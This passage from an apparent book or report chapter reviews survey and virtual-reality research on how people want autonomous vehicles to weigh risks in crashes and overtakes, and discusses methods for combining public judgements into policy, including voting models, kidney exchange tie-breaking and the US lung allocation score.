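Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median participant put the most moral programming at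 85. Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended heavily on how many people it would save. In the second survey, with 451 participants, only 23 per cent approved of it to save a single pedestrian.

In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy different AVs. The median was 50 out of 100 for an AV that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to minimise casualties. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people think everyone would be better off if all AVs minimised casualties, but each person is tempted to ride in one that does not.

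A government could remove the temptation by requiring every AV to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for such a law stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save 10 lives. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. If the law saved 10 lives a year and AVs as a whole saved 1,000, a four-day delay would cancel out a year's benefit from the law.

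This argument relies on what people said about a product they could not buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues themselves expected attitudes to change. It also assumes that riders choose the algorithm. In a driverless taxi, the operating company chooses it, and passengers may never learn how the planner weighs their safety, but the company may still want to promise its customers protection.

### How the Moral Machine measured preferences

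*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from an online game that attracted over 2.3 million people. In each dilemma, an AV could stay on course or swerve, and each action would kill a different group of one to five characters. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were split evenly across six attributes: gender, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and whether they were humans or pets. In these 12, the game also randomly varied which group would die if the AV stayed on course, whether one group was inside the AV, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

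There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so no one could answer more than a tiny fraction. Awad and colleagues instead estimated the average effect of each attribute across all the combinations of the others. For age, the calculation is:

effect of being young = Pr(a young character is spared) − Pr(an old character is spared)

The game varied the other attributes at random, so young characters, for example, were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally. Any difference in how often players spared the two groups must therefore come from age. The effect of age was 0.49, which is the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the old. In a choice between a young group and an old one, these probabilities add up to 1, so players spared the young about 75 per cent of the time.

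Players most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour women, fit people and people of high status. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and the car staying on course.

An average of this kind can hide disagreement. An effect of 0.49 could mean that three quarters of players always spare the young while the rest always spare the old, or that every player spares the young in three quarters of cases. A weak effect for pedestrians could mean that few people care about the distinction, or that two groups have strong, opposing preferences that nearly cancel out. A government would face much more opposition in the second case.

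### Differences between countries

About 493,000 players answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference or changed it by as much as 0.1. Differences between countries mattered more. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 players each and grouped those with similar preferences into three clusters.

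| Cluster | Examples | How preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Weaker for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some countries with French influence | Stronger for the young, high status, women and fit people, weaker for humans over pets |

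The moderate preference for sparing people who crossed legally was similar across the three clusters but varied between countries. Players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people elsewhere are more used to seeing rules broken without punishment. Planners like the Munich one give less weight to the risk of someone who breaks a rule, and a reduction that seems fair in Germany may seem harsh in a city where few people wait for a green light.

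People in more unequal countries also favoured high-status characters more strongly. This preference may reflect existing inequality rather than a considered view about how AVs should behave, so it is a poor reason to program AVs differently in those countries.

The players were volunteers, so they do not represent their countries. The large sample makes the margin of error on the age effect tiny but does not correct for who chose to play. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the clusters match known cultural groupings, which random or careless answers would not, and that people interested in AVs are likely to be among the first to use them. The second reply does not account for pedestrians who will never use an AV but will have to share the road with one.

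### When equal treatment is an option

Someone who chooses between saving a man and saving a woman does not necessarily want an AV to take gender into account. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this distinction with 2,352 people from samples designed to resemble the American and British populations. Some participants had to say which of two groups an AV should save, as in the Moral Machine. Others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally.

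Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Most people given that option also chose equal treatment for age, fitness and social status. Participants without it gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's players. This suggests that, at least in these two countries, the Moral Machine's forced choices distorted its results more than its reliance on volunteers did.

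People may have picked equal treatment only because that answer did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray asked another 843 Americans, this time with a third answer stating that the AV should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Large majorities still wanted AVs to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). The exception was obeying the law, as 53.1 per cent wanted AVs to favour people who did. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans would rather allow an AV that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considered personal features.

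In their published reply, Awad and colleagues restate their view that policymakers benefit from knowing what citizens prefer in critical situations. In their original paper, they partly defend the method by noting that players could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car continue straight ahead. Such players would ignore gender and add nothing to its measured effect. But the game never offered equal treatment as an answer, and many players may not have thought to express it through such a rule.

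The same person can sincerely want AVs to ignore gender and still choose to save the woman if forced to choose. The question about equal treatment is more useful to designers, because they have to decide what information the planner may use. Bigman and Gray argue that a survey forcing people to choose between Black and white pedestrians might reveal a bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars.

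Support for equal treatment does not determine how an AV should drive, because equal treatment can mean either giving everyone's risk the same weight or making everyone's risk equal. These two meanings favour different overtakes in the invented example. Bigman and Gray's participants rejected discrimination by personal features, but they did not choose between the two meanings.

### Imagining oneself as passenger or pedestrian

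Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, gave pedestrians' interests more attention than most earlier surveys. In four experiments in Germany, they randomly assigned 1,390 people to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. An AV had to hit either the pedestrians or an obstacle, and hitting the obstacle would kill everyone in the AV. Two experiments involved one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two involved one pedestrian and the same numbers of passengers.

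In all four experiments, participants who imagined being passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the people in the AV, and those who imagined being pedestrians were the most willing. The gap remained even when ten lives were at stake on one side. But participants in every role became more willing to save the larger group as it grew, and most of those who imagined being passengers would give up their own life to save several pedestrians. Mayer and colleagues ran each pair of experiments once with mostly young students and once with an older, more varied group, and the main results were the same.

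To look good, people might exaggerate their willingness to die for others. Mayer and colleagues tested this by asking 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whom an AV could save only by killing its five passengers. Some said directly whether the AV should do so. Others saw a statement about what the AV should do next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither, which kept their answer about the AV secret.

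Nobody can work out an individual's opinion from such an answer, but researchers can estimate the share of the group that holds it. Let π be the share who want the AV to save them, and p the share born in November or December, which is 15.8 per cent in Germany. The share λ answering "both or neither" is then:

λ = π·p + (1 − π)·(1 − p)

Solving for π gives (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1). If 57 per cent answered "both or neither", for example, π would be about 40 per cent.

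The secret method gave an estimate of 40.1 per cent, against 41.0 per cent for direct questions. Given the margins of error, direct questions could have understated selfishness by at most about 6 percentage points. The same kind of method had reduced the share of people claiming to wash their hands properly from 94.5 to 78.1 per cent. Most participants therefore seem to have been honest about preferring self-sacrifice, although this does not show what they would do in real danger. The test also covered only imagined pedestrians, not people choosing a car for themselves.

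Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, used virtual reality to put 184 people in roles including passenger, pedestrian and observer. In one scenario, a car had to endanger either two pedestrians or its two occupants. When the car could avoid the pedestrians by hitting a parked van, participants in every role almost always preferred that (an estimated probability of 0.99). When it could avoid them only by driving off a cliff, about half preferred that (0.53), and passengers were significantly less willing than pedestrians or observers. Participants were also less confident in their judgements about the cliff (44 out of 100, compared with 67 for the van). The same number of people were at risk in both cases, so the difference probably reflects how badly participants expected the occupants to be hurt.

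Participants gave largely similar answers for human drivers and AVs, but had a somewhat stronger preference for AVs to minimise harm. In a second study, 368 people from 24 countries judged simple animations online. They were more willing for a car to swerve into one person to save several if that person was on a road rather than a pavement, but the number of people mattered more than the location. This contrasts with Germany's official ethics guidelines, under which cars should not sacrifice uninvolved people.

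### Driving in virtual reality

In other virtual-reality studies, participants steered the car themselves. Mayer and colleagues report that Faulhaber and colleagues, in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), found that drivers became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number of people they could save rose from one to five, but that larger groups did not increase their willingness further. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues could describe most drivers' choices with a single scale that ranked people above animals and the young above the old.

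According to Kallioinen and colleagues, Miguel Luzuriaga and two co-authors found that people programming an AV were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were. People may therefore endorse a more generous rule when they have time to think than they would follow at the wheel. Krügel and Uhl see this difference as an opportunity, because an AV can follow a principle its passengers endorsed earlier, even if self-interest would sway them in the moment.

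Simulator experiments are more vivid than questionnaires, but participants know that nobody will die. The experiments also test emergencies, when drivers have little time to think, so they are weak evidence about how much room people want to leave a cyclist on an ordinary street.

### When injury is uncertain

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced certain death with a stated chance of serious injury or death. Participants in the United States programmed their own AV for a tunnel in which it would either hit a wall, endangering them, or hit five pedestrians. In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same chance of injury, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The 94 participants became less willing to choose the wall as this chance rose, even though hitting the pedestrians became more dangerous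 too.

A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately. Participants chose the wall more often when their own risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. In a third experiment, 111 people could set how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the AV should switch to the wall. The average threshold was always lower than the risk to the driver.

A threshold just below the driver's own risk shows only that people value their own safety less than five times as highly as a stranger's, because there were five pedestrians and one driver. An AV that minimised expected injuries would choose the wall once the risk to each pedestrian exceeded a fifth of the driver's risk. If the driver's risk were 50 per cent, it would switch at 10 per cent. A participant who set the threshold at 40 per cent would therefore still be valuing their own safety four times as highly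 as a pedestrian's.

The experiments show that people respond to the probability of injury as well as to the number of people. But even the lowest risk tested, 10 per cent, is more than 10,000 times the highest collision probability in the overtaking example. The experiments cover emergencies with uncertain injuries, not ordinary driving.

### Positioning an AV between two road users

Krügel and Uhl studied a situation closer to ordinary driving. In December 2021 they asked 1,807 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and region, to place an AV between two other road users. Participants could move it sideways in 99 small steps. They were told that a collision was very unlikely, that moving closer to someone made hitting them more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. Red bars showed how the collision probabilities changed as the AV moved. Their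 sum was lowest when the AV was exactly in the middle.

Most participants saw a car on each side of the AV, with one to five people in each car. They placed the AV closer to the car with fewer people. For each additional person in the fuller car, they moved the AV an average of 2.2 steps farther from it when the AV was empty, and 1.6 steps when they imagined riding in the AV. The difference was not statistically significant, so Krügel and Uhl found no sign that people became more selfish when their own life was at risk. However, the margin of error was wide enough that imagining the ride could have reduced the distance moved per additional person by more than half.

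By moving the AV towards the emptier car, participants who imagined themselves as passengers knowingly accepted a slightly higher chance of dying to protect the larger group. In a follow-up with 108 people from the original sample, 92 per cent correctly answered that the middle was safest for the AV.

Other participants saw a cyclist on one side and a car on the other. When the car held one person, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, but this difference was not statistically significant either. When it held more people, they moved the AV towards the cyclist. A collision in this experiment was just as fatal for people in cars as for cyclists, so these results do not show that the public is indifferent to cyclists' vulnerability. Krügel and Uhl suggest that any extra room for cyclists might reflect the smaller danger they pose to others rather than their vulnerability.

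### Does self-protection weaken at low risk?

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death. They compare this to someone who may enter a burning building to rescue a child if there is a chance of surviving. But different questions could explain much of the contrast between their results and those of Bonnefon and colleagues. Bonnefon and colleagues found the strongest self-protection when they asked what people would buy, whereas Krügel and Uhl asked where the AV should drive. Participants in both studies were fairly generous when answering a moral question.

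Mayer and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they also asked Germans what an AV should do and assigned their roles at random.

| Study | Danger to people in the AV | Question | Effect of imagining oneself in the AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues | Certain death | What would you buy? | Strong preference for protection |
| Mayer and colleagues | Certain death | What should the AV do? | Less willing to sacrifice the AV's passengers |
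| Kallioinen and colleagues, cliff | Probably fatal | Which action is more acceptable? | Less willing to endanger the occupants |
| Kallioinen and colleagues, parked van | Probably milder | Which action is more acceptable? | No clear effect |
| Krügel and Uhl | Very small chance of death | Where should the AV drive? | No clear effect |

The two scenes from Kallioinen and colleagues are especially helpful because the same people judged both. These scenes and the experiments by de Melo and colleagues support the idea that people protect themselves less when they face less danger.

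The same moderately selfish person could seem generous on Krügel and Uhl's slider and selfish in a dilemma, without having different values at low risk. Near the middle of the slider, a small move towards the emptier car shifts danger to it from the fuller one but hardly changes the AV's total chance of a collision. Suppose one car holds five people and the other holds one, and each step towards a car makes hitting it 10 per cent more likely. An AV passenger who valued everyone's life equally would minimise expected deaths by moving the AV about six steps from the middle, towards the emptier car. A passenger who valued their own life five times as highly as anyone else's would still move it nearly three steps, but would refuse to die for four strangers in a dilemma.

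When participants imagined riding in the AV, increasing the number of people in the fuller car from one to five moved the AV by an estimated 6.5 steps, with a margin of error from about 2 to 11. Krügel and Uhl's results therefore support letting an AV accept a small extra risk to its passengers to protect more people outside it. They do not show that passengers value everyone's life equally, or that passengers would choose such an AV over one that protected them more.

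A stronger test would ask the same people both what an AV should do and which AV they would ride in, while varying the risk of death from one in a million to certainty. It could also give participants money that they lose if "their" vehicle crashes, as Krügel and Uhl propose. That would measure self-interest better than a hypothetical question, although losing money is very different from risking one's life.

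### How far public answers should guide policy

One objection to the Moral Machine is that it assumes a certainty about people's attributes and fates that real AVs lack. Awad and colleagues admit this but say they had to keep the experiment manageable. The criticism is much weaker for age, because an AV can often distinguish a child from an adult. Krügel and Uhl's results also depend on information that an AV may lack, the number of people in the cars beside it. They suggest that connected vehicles could share this number in future.

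People's answers can also change with what they learn about others. In a fourth experiment, de Melo and colleagues told some of 200 participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, and others that most had chosen the pedestrians. Participants tended to follow the reported majority. Mayer and colleagues cite a similar effect in a study where people first considered a dilemma without knowing which affected person they would be. In a later dilemma, they more often chose to save the larger number.

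Mayer and colleagues' replications show that average answers can be stable across different groups, but none of these studies asked the same people again months later. Changing an answer after considering the pedestrian's position may improve it, but merely copying a reported majority does not. Awad and colleagues expected preferences to change once AVs had killed identifiable people. The most recent of these surveys dates from 2021, so its results may not reflect how people feel now that driverless taxis operate in several cities.

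Researchers disagree about what policymakers should do with such results. Kallioinen and colleagues say that answers to simplified dilemmas should not be the basis for laws or ethical rules. Awad and colleagues also think public opinion should not decide policy, but they argue that governments need to know where it conflicts with their rules. For example, a government that forbids AVs to favour children should have an explanation ready before a child dies in a crash.

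Krügel and Uhl would go further and consider training driving software on citizens' judgements, perhaps collected in a popular vote. They draw on contract theories of ethics, under which imposing a risk on people is justified only if they have agreed that it is acceptable. But a representative survey does not mean that everyone has agreed. If 80 per cent of a city accepts cars passing cyclists more closely, the cyclists among the other 20 per cent have still not consented to the risk. Combining many people's judgements into one policy therefore raises a separate problem of fairness.

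Surveys seem most useful for finding rules that the public would reject and for testing whether people understand a trade-off. They provide much weaker support for discrimination that people endorse only when given no other option, and the law may forbid such discrimination.

Also, none of these studies let participants slow the AV to reduce risk, which is the most common trade-off in driving. The dilemmas made stopping impossible, and Krügel and Uhl's slider moved the AV only sideways. Participants' answers therefore cannot be used to determine how many seconds an AV should wait behind a cyclist. Researchers could ask participants to choose among the three trajectories from the overtaking example, after telling them each person's risk and the 20-second delay. Each participant would be randomly assigned to imagine being the passenger, the cyclist or the oncoming driver.

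## Turning many people's judgements into one policy

Even a perfect survey of what people want from AVs would leave a further value judgement about how to combine their answers. Suppose five people have to agree on which of the two overtakes in the invented example an AV should make. They count a unit of risk to the cyclist as 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 times as important as a unit of risk to the people in the two cars. For someone with weight w, the total weighted risk is 1.0·w + 2.42 for the Wide overtake and 3.0·w + 0.06 for the Close one, so the Wide one is better whenever w is above 1.18. The Wide overtake is therefore better if the AV uses the mean of the five weights, 2.2, but the Close one is better if it uses the median, 1. The Close one would also win a vote by three to two.

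The mean lets a strong concern count for more, which seems right if the fifth person is the only one of the five who cycles. But it also gives that person an incentive to exaggerate, since claiming a weight of 60 would raise the mean further. The median removes this incentive, but it would stay at 1 however badly the other two wanted cyclists protected. The mean also depends on how the survey question is worded. If the question were how much the car occupants' risk counts relative to the cyclist's, the same five people would answer 1, 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/6. The mean of those answers is 0.73, which corresponds to a weight of 1.36 on the cyclist's risk instead of 2.2.

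### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, automated this kind of choice for the crash dilemmas in the Moral Machine. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences to the answers.
3. Average the models into one.
4. When a new dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the averaged model predicts.

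They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 players. The model describes each outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of girls or male executives affected, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A voter has a weight for each feature, and β is the list of those weights. The voter's score for an outcome is β·x plus some random variation, so the probability of preferring x to z is:

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

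Φ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50 per cent, and 2 becomes about 98 per cent. The third step takes the mean of all N voters' weights:

β_average = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

Noothigattu and colleagues do this in advance because an AV has no time to consult a million models in an emergency. They intend the system only for dilemmas that neither engineering nor the law can settle.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the models are combined into one. The outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome do worse for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count, in which outcomes earn points for their place in each voter's ranking.

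With the averaged model, the Borda winner also stays the same if a losing option drops out, which is not true of the Borda count in general. Suppose half of the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins, but if u and v drop out, y wins. A stable winner would matter in an AV because its list of possible trajectories changes several times a second.

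However, this guarantee applies to the averaged model, not to the voters themselves. In the five-person example, a direct vote chooses the Close overtake, but all of these rules would choose the Wide one from the averaged weight of 2.2. The rules agree with each other because averaging has already removed the disagreement among the voters.

To find out how often this happens, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda count over the individual models. The two picked the same winner in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging changed few results in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but the comparison does not show that the individual models matched real people. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when fitted to 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 per cent when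 fitted to 100. Moral Machine players gave only about 14 answers each, too few to determine 23 weights.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to a more familiar standard, that one option is better than another if a majority prefers it. Many well-known voting rules also meet this standard, given suitable assumptions about how the system learns preferences. How to stop voters from manipulating the result is still an open question.

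### Inferring weights from a few answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, get more out of a few answers by assuming that members of a group, such as a country, have related values. Their model first reduces the characters and circumstances in a dilemma to 18 general features, such as being old or being a doctor. It then treats each person's weights as a variation on the group's:

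wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here wᵢ is person i's list of weights and w_group is the group's average. Σ describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who values saving infants highly probably also values saving pregnant women highly, so their answer about infants helps predict their answer about pregnant women. The method, hierarchical Bayesian inference, estimates the individual weights, the group average and Σ together.

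Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight answers from each person and predicted that person's other five. Its predictions improved as they increased the number of people from 4 to 128, while a model that treated each person separately did not improve. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to decide when the model rated the two options as nearly equal. This is some evidence that the weights reflect how people decide.

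When someone has given few answers, the model moves their estimated weights towards the group average, which can change the result of a vote. Suppose it moves each of the five people halfway towards the mean of 2.2. Their weights become 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 2.1 and 4.1. All are above 1.18, so a vote among the models is unanimous for the Wide overtake, even though three of the five people prefer the Close one. More answers per person would weaken this effect. Kim and colleagues do not combine people's weights into a policy, but they call the voting method a natural complement to their own. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using the hierarchical model to make up for short questionnaires. Anyone who combines the two methods should check that preferences vary about as much among the models as among the people.

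### Minorities, prejudice and uninformed voters

A majority can outvote the same minority every time. If most voters drive and few cycle, a vote on how cars should overtake cyclists will be decided mainly by people who never bear the cyclist's risk. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters as several typical groups instead of one average. That would keep a minority's view in the summary, but someone would still have to decide how much each group counts, and the proof about voting rules would no longer apply.

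The resulting policy also inherits popular prejudices. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that much of the noise from careless or badly informed players cancels out. Random errors do cancel in a large sample, but a bias that most people share remains. Moral Machine players tended to favour people of high status, so a model that accurately averages their answers will do so too. Deleting status from the model's features would remove that bias, but the system's designers, rather than the voters, decide whether to do that.

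Noothigattu and colleagues concede that using gender and profession may be wrong, and that their data do not include probabilities or degrees of harm. The missing data are the more serious problem for ordinary driving.

### Panels and commissions

A smaller group can learn about a problem before it decides. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. The organisers survey the participants' opinions before and after. Such a panel could learn what a risk of one in a million means and hear from cyclists, which a player of an online game rarely does. But a few hundred people will include hardly any wheelchair users, and the organisers can influence the outcome by how they choose the briefings and experts.

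Expert commissions can reject a popular view and explain why. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by age in 2017, whereas most Moral Machine players spared the young. However, such commissions are unelected, and the German one set out principles rather than weights. A principle against sacrificing uninvolved people does not determine how many seconds an AV should wait behind a cyclist.

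A commission is well placed to decide which features a planner may use, because that decision should not depend on how many people share a prejudice. A panel of citizens is better placed to judge how much delay to accept for a reduction in risk, since reasonable people can disagree about this and the answer affects everyone.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

In medicine, researchers have collected public judgements and built them into an allocation algorithm. Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie for the most transplants, so the algorithm has to choose between them.

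Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, had the public decide how. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age came first, with 80 people for it and 10 against, although the instructions had used age as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) followed. Another 289 people then chose between eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the choices into a score p for each patient:

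P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using these scores as weights, because a score of 0.24 means about 81 per cent of people would choose the healthy patient over the one with skin cancer in remission, not that the healthy patient's life is worth four times as much. Freedman and colleagues make the same point and use the scores only to break ties, so the algorithm never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient.

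Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the scores were used. Without the scores, the rate was about the same for all eight types of patient, but with them the most preferred type found a match nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the change affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed the results, so they depended on the ranking rather than the exact numbers.

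Even when used only to break ties, then, public opinion had a large effect on people who already had poor chances. Similarly, if a planner with thresholds used public preferences to choose between trajectories below its risk limit, those preferences could affect a large share of ordinary manoeuvres. In a planner with a weighted cost, the exact numbers would matter too.

A later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), deals with disagreement by drawing weights at random from the range of views that people hold, instead of fixing one set. With the five people above, an AV using this method would make the Close overtake 60 per cent of the time and the Wide one 40 per cent, so everyone's view would have some influence. On the road, random choice has a drawback that it lacks in a hospital, because cyclists and drivers stay safe partly by predicting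 what an approaching vehicle will do.

### How stable such judgements are

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants with enough answers to analyse. In three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, participants gave the answer they chose less often at most 1 per cent of the time. In three controversial cases they did so 12 to 14 per cent of the time, mostly when their own weights implied that the two patients were about equally deserving. They took longer over these answers, so haste does not seem to be the cause.

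Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on an average of 80 per cent of all possible choices, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices. Even when a simulated person followed a fixed rule, the models agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Still, much of the apparent moral disagreement between people may be variation within each person.

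The experiment is small, and fewer than two thirds of the recruits answered enough questions to count. It also does not measure how much a group's average changes from day to day. That average may be quite stable if individual changes are random. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly, so that a passing mood has less influence. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about kidney allocation that test the more basic assumption that people have stable, well-defined preferences.

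### The US lung allocation score

The United States already uses a weighted composite score to decide who receives a donated lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for allocating organs, introduced the score in March 2023 and changed it in 2026. A candidate can earn up to 100 points, and the one with the highest score comes first on the list.

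| Goal | Maximum points from 2023 | Maximum points from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access for children (20, later 18.9) and past living donors (5, later 4.7) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, describe how OPTN's lung committee arrived at the original weights. The previous system sorted candidates into 36 ranked classes before comparing individuals. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not overtake one at 249 miles with a better-matched blood type, however much more urgent the first patient's need. An analysis of that system's implicit weights found that, for adult donors, distance made up 81 per cent of the total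 weight and medical priority only 10 per cent.

In a public exercise in 2020, 196 patients, professionals and others compared the goals in pairs. They gave about 40 per cent of the weight to biological factors that make a match hard to find. Except for people who worked in organ procurement, they gave little to efficiency. But the committee tested ten sets of weights in simulations and settled on 15 per cent for biology. In the simulation, the chosen weights reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. The committee could see before it decided that giving urgency twice the weight of later survival would have reduced these deaths to 231, but that slightly more recipients would have died within two years of their transplant (23.71 instead of 23.44 per cent).

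The weights alone do not determine the exchange rates, because each goal also has a curve that converts a patient's condition into points. For survival after a transplant the curve is a straight line, so having once donated an organ counts as much as one extra year of expected survival. For urgency the curve is steep at one end:

points = 25 · (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant. A drop from 60 days to 30 adds about 4.6 points, while a drop from 330 to 300 adds only 0.4. The committee argued that this was fair because a patient with little time left has few chances of another offer.

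In September 2023 OPTN changed the score's points for blood type to improve access for patients with type O. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that in November 2025 its board took emergency action to raise the weight on distance because lungs were increasingly going to patients out of the official order. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the order easier to follow. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and lapse after a year unless the board adopts them.

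The increase from 10 to 15 points understates the change, because the board also replaced the curve. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one at 400 miles. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points, nearly half the bonus for being a child. In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, patients and doctors warned that more people would die waiting. Several claimed that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change.

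### What carries over to driving

An AV company or regulator could copy much of this process. It could work out the weights implicit in the current software, ask the public for its priorities, simulate several options, and publish the chosen weights together with the curves. People could hardly have disputed the treatment of distance if OPTN had kept its formulas secret. The lung score also shows that a weighted sum can be public, though companies rarely publish theirs.

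Individual decisions in medicine and driving are much harder to compare. Doctors have a patient's records and some time before they must allocate a lung. If a score treats a patient unfairly, the hospital can request an exception, and nine members of a twelve-person review board consider the request. An AV has a fraction of a second to act and almost no information about the people around it, and a cyclist cannot appeal before the AV overtakes. These differences are a reason to use fewer personal features in driving than in medicine. But a company sets the weights months before any particular manoeuvre, so it has time to choose them carefully.

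Lung allocation also distributes a benefit among people who have all asked for it, and none of them has a prior right to a particular lung. An AV, by contrast, imposes risk on people who have not asked for anything. A majority's preference is therefore weaker support for letting an AV pass close to someone than for a rule about who gets a lung.

### Letting owners choose

One response to moral disagreement is not to set a common policy. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" with which the user of an AV chooses how it weighs lives in an unavoidable crash. At one end the AV favours other people, at the other end its passengers, and in the middle it treats everyone alike. They argue that the user would then make the choice and be responsible for it, much as a human driver is today.

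The knob also affects people who don't choose its setting. In the invented example, if an altruistic owner reduces the weight on the passenger's risk from 1 to below about 0.69, the AV switches from the Close overtake to the Wide one. That switch also endangers the oncoming driver, who hasn't agreed to the setting.

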